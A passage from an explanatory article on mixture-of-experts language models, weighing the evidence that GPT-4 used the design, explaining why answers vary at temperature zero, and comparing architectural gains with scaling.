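Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons for such odd pairings. The first is that subjects that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other. The second is load balancing, because when a batch covers only a few subjects, keeping the load even means splitting each subject between many experts. Their evidence comes from two fairly small models, and even their best descriptions predicted an expert's selection only moderately well, so much of the routing remains unexplained.

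The router chooses experts based on the token's list of numbers. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) point out that a router only multiplies this list by fixed weights, so tokens with similar lists must go to similar experts. They followed the word "apple" through gpt-oss-20b, once in an everyday sentence and once in a programming context. The first layer's router picked largely the same experts both times, but routers in later layers picked increasingly different ones as the context changed the list. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that experts in the late layers of OLMoE can have very narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language.

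Other evidence suggests that experts do specialize by subject. DeepSeek found that different kinds of text loaded its experts differently, especially without the auxiliary loss, and Wang and colleagues regard Mixtral as an exception among published models. They suspect that its developers built it from copies of an already trained dense model, which would leave the experts similar to one another. *What Gets Activated* (2026) identified experts associated with mathematics even in Mixtral. The model scored 82.1% on mathematics when the researchers raised these experts' weights and 78.1% when they lowered them. Lasy and colleagues cite other researchers who could reliably turn a model's safety refusals on or off by disabling a small set of experts. Lasy and colleagues reply that these results show that an expert takes part in a task, but not that it is used only for that task.

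Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reconcile much of this in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* by looking at neurons, the small units inside each expert. In six models, they identified the 6.25% of neurons that mattered most for a given kind of text, such as mathematics, medicine or code. Two samples of the same kind shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared only 15–24%. The neurons for one subject were spread unevenly over experts that also served other subjects, and experts with more than their share of a subject's neurons also received more of its tokens. If customer service follows the same pattern, the neurons that matter for refunds are scattered among experts that also do other work, so a model has no refund expert that engineers could inspect or retrain separately.

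## Was GPT-4 a mixture of experts, and did that explain its varying answers?

Hotz was probably right that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts, but he seems to have got some details wrong. Nearly all the evidence comes from people outside OpenAI. Some people argued that GPT-4's inconsistent answers were a sign of this design, but that argument has turned out to be weak.

### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model as a "Transformer-style model" that learned to predict the next token and was then trained further using human feedback. OpenAI withheld the architecture, size and training compute, citing competition and safety. Dense models and mixtures of experts can both be transformers, so the description fits either.

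OpenAI did publish a chart relating its models' loss to their training compute. Its researchers fitted the formula L = aC^b + c, where L is loss and C is training compute, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the formula accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. But the chart doesn't show how OpenAI divided that compute between parameters and text, and it gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, not in absolute amounts.

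Outsiders tried to estimate GPT-4's size anyway. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), a paper from the same month, combined the chart with Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws to estimate about 17 trillion parameters and 28 trillion training tokens, some 60 times the text available for GPT-3. Partly because these numbers were so large, the paper suggested that GPT-4 was closer to a mixture of experts. People therefore suspected this three months before Hotz spoke. The estimate is weak evidence, though, because it assumed that a model's loss on computer code is comparable to its loss on ordinary text, and it relied on laws that Hoffmann and colleagues had already corrected.

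The news site Semafor reported a much smaller figure, one trillion parameters. According to The Decoder, no other source had confirmed this number, and the Semafor journalist would not discuss where it came from.

### The rumours of June and July 2023

Hotz, who is known for unlocking the iPhone and founding the self-driving company Comma.ai, made his claim on the podcast Latent Space. When a host suggested a trillion parameters, he answered that GPT-4 had 220 billion "in each head" and was "an eight-way mixture model". He said OpenAI had trained the same model eight times and then used "some little trick". He added that GPT-4 did "16 inferences", but didn't explain what that meant. He said he knew "some rough numbers on the weights" but less about the training. He named no source, so the claim on its own is hearsay. The hosts described the discussion of GPT-4 in their notes as "mostly rumor".

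Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the machine-learning software PyTorch who worked at OpenAI's competitor Meta, supported the rumour on Twitter on June 20. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) quotes him as writing that he "might have heard the same" and that such information "is passed around". He repeated the claim of eight experts with 220 billion parameters each, but added that they had learned from different data or tasks, a detail missing from Hotz's version. His post shows that the rumour was circulating among well-connected engineers, but not that a second person had seen the model.

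Mikhail Parakhin was better placed to know, because he led Microsoft's Bing, whose chatbot ran on GPT-4. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, he had hinted at the same design a day earlier but never confirmed it explicitly. His hint is some evidence for the design, but it can't support particular numbers.

The most detailed account appeared on July 10 in SemiAnalysis, a chip industry newsletter. Patel and Wong (2023) wrote in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* that they had gathered information from "many sources", but they named none of them in the introduction. Only subscribers could read the detailed figures, though summaries soon leaked. The Decoder published the main figures, and a fuller copy on the web page *GPT 4* includes the number of parameters that all tokens share.

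| | Hotz, June 2023 | SemiAnalysis, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 8 | 16 |
| Parameters in each | 220 billion | about 111 billion |
| Experts used for one token | not stated | 2 |
| Shared parameters | not stated | about 55 billion |
| Total parameters | 1.76 trillion (8 × 220 billion) | about 1.8 trillion |
| Training tokens | not stated | about 13 trillion, counting repeats |

Patel and Wong also gave a technical reason to think GPT-4 was *sparse*, meaning it used only some of its parameters for each token. To produce a token, the chips must read every parameter they use from memory. A very fast reader takes in about 33 tokens a second, so to keep up, chips running a dense model with a trillion parameters would have to read 33 trillion parameters a second. They calculated that a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips could not do this, and put the practical limit for a dense model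 at about 300 billion parameters. Yet OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at human reading speed on older chips, for $0.06 per 1,000 tokens.

This is a good argument against a dense model with a trillion parameters on a server of that kind, but a dense model with 200 billion parameters could have run fast enough. GPT-4's speed is therefore evidence for a mixture of experts only if the unnamed sources were right about its size.

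### Do the numbers fit together?

Sixteen experts of 111 billion parameters have 1.78 trillion in total, and the shared parameters bring the model to 1.83 trillion. That is within 4% of the total from Hotz's figures, although he gave half as many experts. The two accounts probably describe the same model, and one could easily have turned into the other as people repeated it. Two experts of 111 billion parameters have 222 billion, so Hotz's 220 billion may be the size of the pair that processes each token. The 16 in "16 inferences" may be the number of experts. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it would explain how his total could be nearly right when his description of the model is odd.

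His description is odd because developers don't normally make a mixture of experts by training one model eight times. The router and the experts learn together, and all the experts in a layer share its attention part. That sharing also affects the total. If each of Hotz's eight models had 220 billion parameters and 55 billion of these were common to all of them, the whole would have

55 + 8 × (220 − 55) = 1,375 billion parameters,

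well short of 1.8 trillion. Developers can start from copies of a single trained model, as Wang and colleagues suspect Mistral did with Mixtral. But they then have to train the copies together with a router, which is more than a little trick.

Hotz's claim of "16 inferences" is harder to defend if he meant it literally. The Decoder took him to mean that GPT-4 produced 16 successive outputs, improving them each time. Running a model with 220 billion parameters 16 times takes about 20 times as much computation as running GPT-3 once. But the leaked SemiAnalysis summary puts the cost of running GPT-4 at only three times that of Davinci, the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3.

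The same summary allows a check on training compute. Two experts and the shared parameters come to 277 billion active parameters, which the summary rounds to 280 billion. With 13 trillion training tokens, the usual formula gives

6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion = 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is about 70 times the compute used to train GPT-3, not far from the hundredfold increase that Patel and Wong say OpenAI wanted. A dense model with 1.8 trillion parameters would have needed 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations to train on the same text, more than six times as many.

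The reported training cost of $63 million also fits. If OpenAI paid a dollar an hour for each Nvidia A100 chip, it bought 63 million chip-hours. Each chip would then have had to average 97 trillion operations a second, or 31% of its maximum, which is realistic for a very large training run. The figures are too consistent to have been invented carelessly, but they could still be one person's well-informed estimate, because anyone who knows these formulas can make the numbers agree.

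### How many independent sources are there?

The claim probably has fewer independent sources than the number of people repeating it suggests. Chintala may have heard the rumour from the same people as Hotz. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, puts GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, and the research group Epoch AI counts it among the models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Both figures are consistent with the leak but may be based on it.

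SemiAnalysis at least did not get the basic idea from Hotz. On January 24, 2023, seven weeks before GPT-4's release, Patel published an article about how GPT-4 would get past the limits of dense models. Patel and Wong say that this article had already outlined the design. Hotz, though, could have learned of the design from SemiAnalysis or one of its sources.

The best support from elsewhere comes from the chipmaker Nvidia. In 2024 it advertised its new GB200 system by estimating how fast it would run "GPT-MoE-1.8T", a mixture of experts with 1.8 trillion parameters. *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* (Tirumala and Wong, 2024), a talk by two of the company's engineers, included the same model in a chart of how AI models had grown. The other models in the chart, such as GPT-3 and Llama 3.1, are all real. One slide also shows a layout called EP16, which divides the experts among 16 groups of chips.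 This normally requires at least 16 experts in a layer, so it fits the SemiAnalysis account better than Hotz's claim of eight experts.

Neither document names GPT-4. The trade publication AIwire (2024) made the connection in its report on a speech by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, where it put GPT-4 at about 1.8 trillion parameters. That sentence is the reporter's own, not a quotation from Huang. Nvidia supplies the chips that run OpenAI's models, so its engineers may well have known the design. But the SemiAnalysis figures had been public for eight months by then, and an engineer who wanted a realistic test case could have copied them.

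OpenAI's later models provide weaker evidence. In August 2025 the company released gpt-oss, a pair of mixture-of-experts models whose parameters anyone can download and inspect. They show that OpenAI knows how to build such models and considers the design worth using, but not that it had already chosen the design for GPT-4 more than two years earlier. By 2025 other leading developers, such as DeepSeek, had adopted it too. The details also differ, since even the smaller gpt-oss model has twice as many experts in each layer as GPT-4 supposedly had, and each expert is far smaller.

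### Did GPT-4's varying answers reveal its design?

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose an airline's agent gives "approve" a probability of 60% and "refuse" 40%. At a temperature of 1, these stay the same. At 0.5, "approve" rises to 69%, and at 0.1, to 98%. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token.

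GPT-4's answers varied even with the temperature set to zero, although an airline using that setting might expect the same decision every time it sent the same request. A 2023 blog post, *Non-determinism in GPT-4 is caused by Sparse MoE*, attributed the variation to the model's architecture.

Its explanation relies on the caps that make some models drop tokens when too many go to one expert. A server handles requests from many users together in a batch, so one user's tokens may compete with other users' tokens for places. If the airline sends the same refund request twice, the word "charge" might reach its expert in one batch and skip it in another because the other users' requests are different. The model may then reach a different decision.

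This can happen in a model with such caps. But the varying answers show that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts only if a dense model would have answered the same way every time, and another cause of variation affects dense models too.

### Rounding errors and busy servers

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, a computer that kept only three significant digits would round 100.4 to 100, so adding 0.4 to 100 twice would still give 100. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and adding that to 100 would give 100.8, which rounds to 101. A language model performs billions of additions for each token. When two tokens have almost the same probability, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks higher.

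This explanation appears in *A question on determinism*, a discussion on OpenAI's user forum. A common version adds that a chip's many processing units finish in an unpredictable order, so the chip adds up their results in an unpredictable order. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He and his colleagues showed that this version is mostly wrong. They multiplied the same two large grids of numbers 1,000 times on one chip and got exactly the same result each time. The operations that a language model normally uses to produce text don't depend on which processing unit finishes first.

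The answers do depend on how many requests the server is handling. When there are many, each processing unit can add up all the numbers for one request. When there are only a few, some units would be idle, so the software splits each sum between several units and combines their partial results, which changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. The server would give the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests again. But users can't control how busy the server is, so the answers seem to them to vary at random.

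To measure the effect, the team gave Qwen3-235B-A22B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the team replaced the calculation routines with ones that always add in the same order, whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

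Qwen3-235B-A22B is a mixture of experts with 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active for each token. Its router and experts were in place in both tests, and the variation still disappeared. A mixture of experts can therefore give perfectly repeatable answers. The team replaced the routines for matrix multiplication, attention and a step that rescales numbers, all of which dense models also use.

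Other evidence suggests that GPT-4 was not unusual. *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (2025) tested five commercially hosted models ten times on each of eight tasks, with settings that should have made their answers repeatable. None was consistent, and accuracy on the same task varied by up to 15% between runs. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also describes varying batch size as the largest cause. LMSYS built on the Thinking Machines method to make SGLang, a program for running language models, give repeatable answers.

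Outsiders could not run GPT-4 on their own chips, so none of this establishes what happened inside it. If OpenAI put caps on its experts, the effect described in the blog post would have added to the variation. A router could also magnify rounding errors. When two experts have nearly the same score, a tiny difference can send a token to the other expert, which has different weights. GPT-4's design may therefore have made its answers vary more than a dense model's.

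The variation is still almost useless for identifying the design, because both kinds of model produce it. Suppose, for illustration, that all services running mixtures of experts give varying answers and that 95% of services running dense models do too. Someone who thought the two designs equally likely before seeing GPT-4's answers vary should raise the probability of a mixture of experts from 50% to only 51%.

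The newer explanation is good news for the airline, because engineers can remove this kind of inconsistency without changing the model, although the fix slows the server down. In a test with a smaller model, Thinking Machines needed 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with the standard software and 42 seconds with the best repeatable version. The fix also only makes answers to identical requests consistent. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, it will refuse that request every time, and a customer who words it differently may still get a different decision.

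### How likely each claim is

The evidence supports some claims about the original GPT-4 much better than others:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 was a mixture of experts | Very likely |
| It had about 1.8 trillion parameters | Likely |
| It had 16 experts in a layer and used two for each token | Plausible, but mostly from one leak |
| OpenAI trained the same model eight times | Probably wrong |
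| GPT-4 ran 16 times to produce an answer | Probably wrong |
| Its architecture was the main cause of its varying answers | Unproven, and not needed to explain them |

The total parameter count is more certain than the number of experts because Hotz, SemiAnalysis and Nvidia all give nearly the same figure, even if not independently. These conclusions apply only to the model OpenAI released in March 2023. By December 2024, according to Erdil, the leading models were about ten times smaller.

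## How does a change of architecture differ from more scale?

If the leaked figures are right, GPT-4 was about ten times larger than GPT-3 and also had a different architecture. Hotz took the new architecture as a sign that making models larger was no longer worthwhile. Researchers compare a better design with more scale by working out how much extra computation would have had the same effect.

### Compute-equivalent gain

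The *compute-equivalent gain* of a new design is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the old design's training compute to match the new one's performance. If the old design needs 7 × 10²² operations to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 10²², the gain is 7. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates a gain of 7.2 for the transformer over other designs, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.3 to 45.7.

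If a laboratory has seven times as much compute and divides the increase evenly between parameters and training text, as Hoffmann and colleagues advised, each grows by a factor of about 2.6, the square root of 7. For a model like Chinchilla, the refitted formula predicts that this would lower the loss by 0.046, about as much as multiplying the parameters alone by ten.

The new design is worth this much only if the ratio of 7 still holds at the size the laboratory wants to train. Engineers test most ideas on small models, and an advantage can shrink or reverse as models grow. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study of data filtering, which removes poor text before training. Filtering helped when compute was scarce, but with enough compute it was best not to filter.

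Researchers can estimate the gain without training any models. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues looked for published cases in which a smaller model with an improvement beat a larger model without it. If the larger model took five times as much compute to train, the improvement is worth at least a fivefold increase in training compute.

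### Constant savings, growing savings and new abilities

Some changes save compute by roughly the same factor at every model size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured several of these by *ablation*, which means removing or reverting one part of a system to see how much it contributed. They changed four parts of a small modern transformer back to older versions: the non-linear step in the feed-forward blocks, the rescaling of numbers between layers, the method for tracking word order, and the learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the savings from the separate tests gave an expected 3.55-fold gain, but reverting all four parts together showed only a 1.33-fold gain. The parts probably suit one another, so changing one makes the others work less well. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where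 it might perform worse than it did in the Model T.

To see whether a gain depends on size, they trained each design at many sizes and fitted

loss = E + A/C^a,

where C is training compute and E is again the unavoidable loss, which they set at 1.9. The exponent a was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.089 for the older version, so the gap between them hardly changes as models grow.

A design with a clearly larger exponent has an advantage that grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues found this when they compared transformers with the *LSTM* (long short-term memory network), a leading design for language before the transformer. The LSTM's exponent was 0.067, so it needs about 31,000 times the compute to halve the avoidable part of its loss, while a transformer needs about 1,700 times. The transformer's measured gain was 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and 29 at a loss of 4.4. A laboratory that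 tested both designs only at the smaller scale would have considerably underestimated the transformer's advantage at the larger one.

A new architecture may also do something that the old one can't do at any practical size. An LSTM processes one token at a time and stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed number of values, so new information can displace old. Attention gives a transformer direct access to every earlier token. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but predicted later tokens less well. If a customer gives a booking reference at the start of a long conversation, an airline agent built on an LSTM may have lost it by the time it issues the refund.

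Gundlach and colleagues point out that compute-equivalent gain has no defined value if the old design levels off before it reaches the target, because no amount of compute would then match the new one. But the long-text example is less well measured than the other two. It comes from LSTMs that were small by today's standards, and a much larger one might do better. Gundlach and colleagues trained on passages of only 128 tokens, so their figures leave out most of the transformer's advantage on long texts.

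### Three estimates of progress

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues made the best-known early estimate of how fast methods improve. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, along with their losses on standard collections of Wikipedia and newspaper text. They then took the Chinchilla formula and replaced the number of parameters with an "effective" number that grows every year:

N_eff = N × e^(g × years),

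and did the same for the training text. If a newer model predicts text better than its size and data would explain, the formula attributes the difference to better methods. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of about 2.7 times a year.

The trend, extended over 2014 to 2023, suggests that better methods had the same effect as using 22,000 times more compute. Actual compute grew about a millionfold over that period, so it contributed more. But the researchers did not observe a 22,000-fold gain anywhere in their data, and they warned that some methods might work only at large scale.

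Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions could add up to such a number. They trained transformers and LSTMs with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and extended the fitted curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for 2023 training budgets. Their total is a gain of 3,360 over the LSTM, which has three parts:

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 budgets | Grows with compute? |
|---|---|---|
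| LSTM to transformer, with size and text in Kaplan's proportions | 352 | yes |
| Kaplan's proportions to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | yes, at large budgets |
| Everything else they counted, including mixtures of experts | 2.6 | they assume not |

With a tiny budget of 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain from new methods might be only a factor of 20. Over ten years, hardware alone would improve by a factor of about 32 if computing power doubled every two years, the trend known as Moore's law. A laboratory with little compute would therefore have gained less from new methods than from new chips.

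The total of 3,360 is uncertain. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860, even with the fitted curve held fixed at the scale of the experiments. An earlier version of the paper gave 6,930, the figure that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses. Researchers have also spent far less effort tuning large LSTMs than large transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might reduce the transformer's advantage. The finding that this advantage grew within the experiments is much more certain than any estimate for 2023.

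The third estimate relies on test scores. No single test covers many years, because old ones become too easy and new ones start out too hard. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Each model has a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and when the two are equal the model scores 50%. They then assumed that

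capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models of the same generation differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same improvement from compute alone would take

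e^(0.297 / 0.168) = 5.9

times as much each year, so they report a gain of about 6 times a year. This depends heavily on k. The first two Llama generations give 5 and 4 times a year, but Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range of uncertainty is 1 to 50.

### Why the estimates differ

One reason is training data. Both studies of published models count better text as better methods, while Gundlach and colleagues left it out of their total. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Han measured its contribution by training small models on different combinations of published model recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, with up to 10¹⁹ operations. At that budget, the newest text was equivalent to 12 times the compute and the newest recipe to 3.7 times. Using both gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. Better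 text may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text too, and the tests were fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice questions.

The estimates also treat scale differently. Suppose a laboratory adopts mixture-of-experts transformers, invents nothing more, and uses more compute every year. In Gundlach and colleagues' calculation, its methods appear to improve by 63% a year compared with LSTMs but not at all compared with dense transformers, because the calculation assumes that mixtures of experts always save a factor of 2 in compute (an assumption that later work disputes). Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' main formula and the *Rosetta Stone* calculation assume that a year of progress is worth the same factor at every compute budget, so they would count some of this laboratory's extra compute as new ideas.

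Published models also make it hard to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more data, because their developers chose both at the same time. Parker Whitfill argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) that this can bias the estimates. In the data behind the 2024 estimate, extra text appears to help much less than it does in experiments that keep the method fixed, so the formula attributes improvements that came from more text to better methods. Whitfill's first rough correction suggests that the estimated rate of progress is about nine times too high.

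| Study | Evidence | Gain per year | Includes better data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Losses of published models | 2.7× | yes |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1× | no |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Benchmark scores of published models | 6× | yes |
| Patel and Han | Small experiments, not extrapolated | 1.57× | yes |

Anson Ho, who led both studies of published models, accepts much of the criticism. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he writes that progress may come mostly from better data and from a few methods that work better at scale. But he calls Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation over five orders of magnitude heroic, and notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by methods that need scale. He guesses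 that the gain, including training after the initial stage, is about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50.

New methods and data have probably saved a lot of compute, but the rate is uncertain. Among the leading models, extra compute seems to have mattered more. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that the training compute of top models rose nearly 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the industry had the same effect as increasing compute about 7.5-fold. For small, efficient models, better methods explained much more of the improvement.

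### What "The Bitter Lesson" claims

People often cite *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019), in support of scaling. Sutton argued that over 70 years of AI research, "general methods that leverage computation" had proved the most effective by a large margin, mainly because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the same amount of computation, which makes it attractive to build human knowledge into their systems. Within a few years they have far more computation, and a general method that can use it overtakes such systems.

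His examples include chess. The computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching enormous numbers of possible moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program a human understanding of the game. In his notes on the essay, Michael Nielsen names search and learning as the main methods that benefit from more computation.

In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton argues for general methods that make good use of extra computation, which need not mean larger models. In his chess example, the computer won by examining more positions, not by having a larger neural network. For an airline, his argument supports an agent that learns from millions of simulated refunds over one that follows rules written by fare experts. It doesn't imply that the agent will become dependable if engineers only add parameters. The argument can also be a reason to change the architecture. LSTMs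 and transformers are both general learning methods, and neither contains a linguist's rules of grammar, so the argument supports whichever makes better use of extra computation.

One objection is that finding these methods takes research, since more computation did not turn LSTMs into transformers. Patel and Han argue that research on model design was valuable mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable. Very large training runs can become unstable, run out of memory or take too long. Choosing a design is also hard, because the one that works best at large scale may look ordinary in a small test, or even worse than the old design.

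A defender of scaling can answer that more compute makes good methods easier to find. Forethought imagines that nobody had discovered the transformer. By 2026, even a badly built one might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a well-built one, and researchers would almost certainly notice the improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because their budgets were growing. With fixed budgets, they might have found methods that made better use of small training runs.

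This answer makes scale more important, but it doesn't show that scale is sufficient, because a laboratory still has to adopt the better method. Gundlach and colleagues estimate, though with uncertainty, that a laboratory that had kept using LSTMs would have needed about 1,300 times as much compute in 2023 as one training transformers in Chinchilla's proportions.

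## Does the turn to mixtures of experts show that scaling had run out?

A laboratory may change its architecture because the old one has stopped improving, as Hotz assumed about GPT-4, or because the new one gives better results for the same money. Experiments on how mixtures of experts scale mostly support the second explanation, although they also suggest that extra experts help with some abilities much more than others.

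### Hotz's argument

Hotz's reasoning on Latent Space had four steps:

1. OpenAI wanted a better model but couldn't practically build one with more than 220 billion parameters.
2. It could have trained the model for longer, but it had already "maxed that out" and was getting diminishing returns.
3. It therefore trained eight models of that size and combined them.
4. "Mixture models are what you do when you're out of ideas", so OpenAI had no better way to improve GPT-4.

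Earlier in the interview he said that a developer can always improve a model by making it bigger or training it longer, so he was not claiming that size had stopped mattering. He objected to larger models because they cost more to use. A model with ten times the parameters costs ten times as much to run, while training a model for longer does not raise the cost of an answer. He expected developers to train smaller models for longer and to find better training methods.

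The figure of 220 billion parameters is wrong as a technical limit, since MT-NLG had 530 billion before GPT-4 existed and Meta later released a dense model with 405 billion. It is more plausible as a limit on the size of model a company can afford to serve to millions of users. Patel and Wong put that limit at about 300 billion.

The refitted Chinchilla formula supports Hotz on diminishing returns. For a dense model with 220 billion parameters and 13 trillion training tokens, the amount in the leaked account of GPT-4, it predicts that ten times as much text would lower the loss by only 0.019, compared with 0.075 for a model like GPT-3. But it also predicts that ten times the parameters would lower the loss by 0.030. Adding parameters was therefore the better next step, and a mixture of experts can do that with less computation than a dense model. However, the formula describes dense models,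 so it can't predict how much of the 0.030 a mixture would gain.

Hotz also said that anyone could get the same result by spending eight times as much. That would be true of eight separate models, but according to the leaked figures, GPT-4 used only about 280 billion of its 1.8 trillion parameters for each token.

### The case that GPT-4 left more room to grow

Some people who believed Hotz's description of GPT-4 drew the opposite conclusion, that OpenAI still had plenty of text left for ordinary scaling. If GPT-4 had been a single dense model with 600 billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, it would have needed 12 trillion tokens. A successor ten times larger would have needed 120 trillion, which may be more good text than exists. By the same rule, a model that uses 220 billion parameters for each token needs only 4.4 trillion.

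The leak a few weeks later weakened this argument. If GPT-4 really was trained on 13 trillion tokens, counting repeats, it had already used as much text as the hypothetical dense model. Mixtures of experts also seem to need more text than dense models. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked out how best to divide a training budget for each design. For a budget of 10²² operations, their formulas imply that the mixture should be trained on about 1.8 times as much text as the dense model, with correspondingly less computation per token. The gap widens as budgets grow.

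The argument is stronger for compute than for text. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a dense model with 1.8 trillion parameters would need 36 trillion tokens. Training it would take 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations, 18 times the leaked estimate for GPT-4. OpenAI could therefore still scale up by a factor of ten or more before reaching the compute that a well-trained dense model of the same total size would have required.

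### A prediction that experts stop helping

The best evidence for Hotz's view came from DeepMind a year before GPT-4. In *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022) trained 168 models, including dense models of six sizes and mixtures with 2 to 512 experts. They compared three ways of choosing an expert: a trained router with an extra step to balance the load, a router trained by reinforcement learning, and a fixed rule based only on the token itself. Under the fixed rule, "charge" went to the same expert in every context.

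Adding experts lowered the loss at every size they tried. Leaving out a correction for very small and very large numbers of experts, their formula is

log L = a log N + b log E + c log N log E + d.

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters used for one token and E is the number of experts. The constant b is negative, so adding experts lowers the loss. But c is positive, so the benefit shrinks as N grows. For the balanced router, b is −0.108 and c is 0.009. Doubling the number of experts lowers the loss by about 1.9% when N is 1 billion, by 0.6% when N is 100 billion, and not at all when N is about a trillion.

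The limit was 937 billion parameters for the balanced router, 85 billion for the router trained by reinforcement learning and 83 billion for the fixed rule. A laboratory whose model already used 220 billion parameters per token would have gained a little from more experts with the balanced router and nothing with the other two methods.

Clark and colleagues trained every model on 130 billion tokens, whatever its size. They warned that their numbers hold only for that amount of text and that the limits should rise with more text. GPT-4 was reportedly trained on a hundred times as many tokens.

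### Finer experts and longer training

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, argued that the fixed amount of training text had produced the predicted limit. Mixtures need longer training than dense models to become competitive. If the model grows but the amount of text stays fixed, both designs end up undertrained, and this hurts the mixture's performance more.

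The team carried out more than 100 training runs, with models of 129 million to 3.7 billion parameters and 16 to 130 billion tokens. Each layer stored 64 times as many expert parameters as it used for a token. They also varied the size of the experts. Their *granularity*, G, is the number of pieces into which they split each standard expert. At G = 16, the router picks 16 times as many experts, each a sixteenth of the standard size. The results fit

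L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β,

where N is now the total number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. This is the Chinchilla formula with a size penalty that depends on granularity. With their values for g, γ and a (2.1, 0.58 and 18.1), splitting each expert into 16 cuts that penalty by 8%. The text penalty also shrinks faster than in a dense model. Ten times as much text removes 29% of it for a mixture and 25% for a dense model.

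When model size, training text and granularity are all chosen well, the formula predicts that a mixture trained with 10²⁰ operations matches a dense model trained with 20 times as many. Above 10²⁵ operations, about the scale of GPT-4, the predicted advantage exceeds 40 times. The runs reached only about 10²⁰ operations, so the evidence that the advantage grows with scale is stronger than the evidence for the exact figure. In a timed test of a small model, splitting experts into eight pieces gave the best result, and at 16 the extra routing work cancelled the gain from smaller experts.

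Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, fixed the training compute and varied *sparsity*, the share of experts that a token doesn't use. (For DeepSeek-V3's routed experts, that is 248 out of 256, or 97%.) As sparsity rose, the best model for a given compute budget reached a lower loss. It also had more parameters in total but used fewer for each token, which left enough compute to train it on more text. The benefit was about the same at every budget they tested.

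Abnar and colleagues found one exception. When they fixed the total number of parameters, as an engineer with limited memory has to do, high sparsity hurt models that were small for their compute budget, because such models have so few active parameters that they do too little computation on each token. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, a study from August 2026, found the main result again in its own training runs, where greater sparsity lowered the achievable loss at every compute budget.

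### A sevenfold saving

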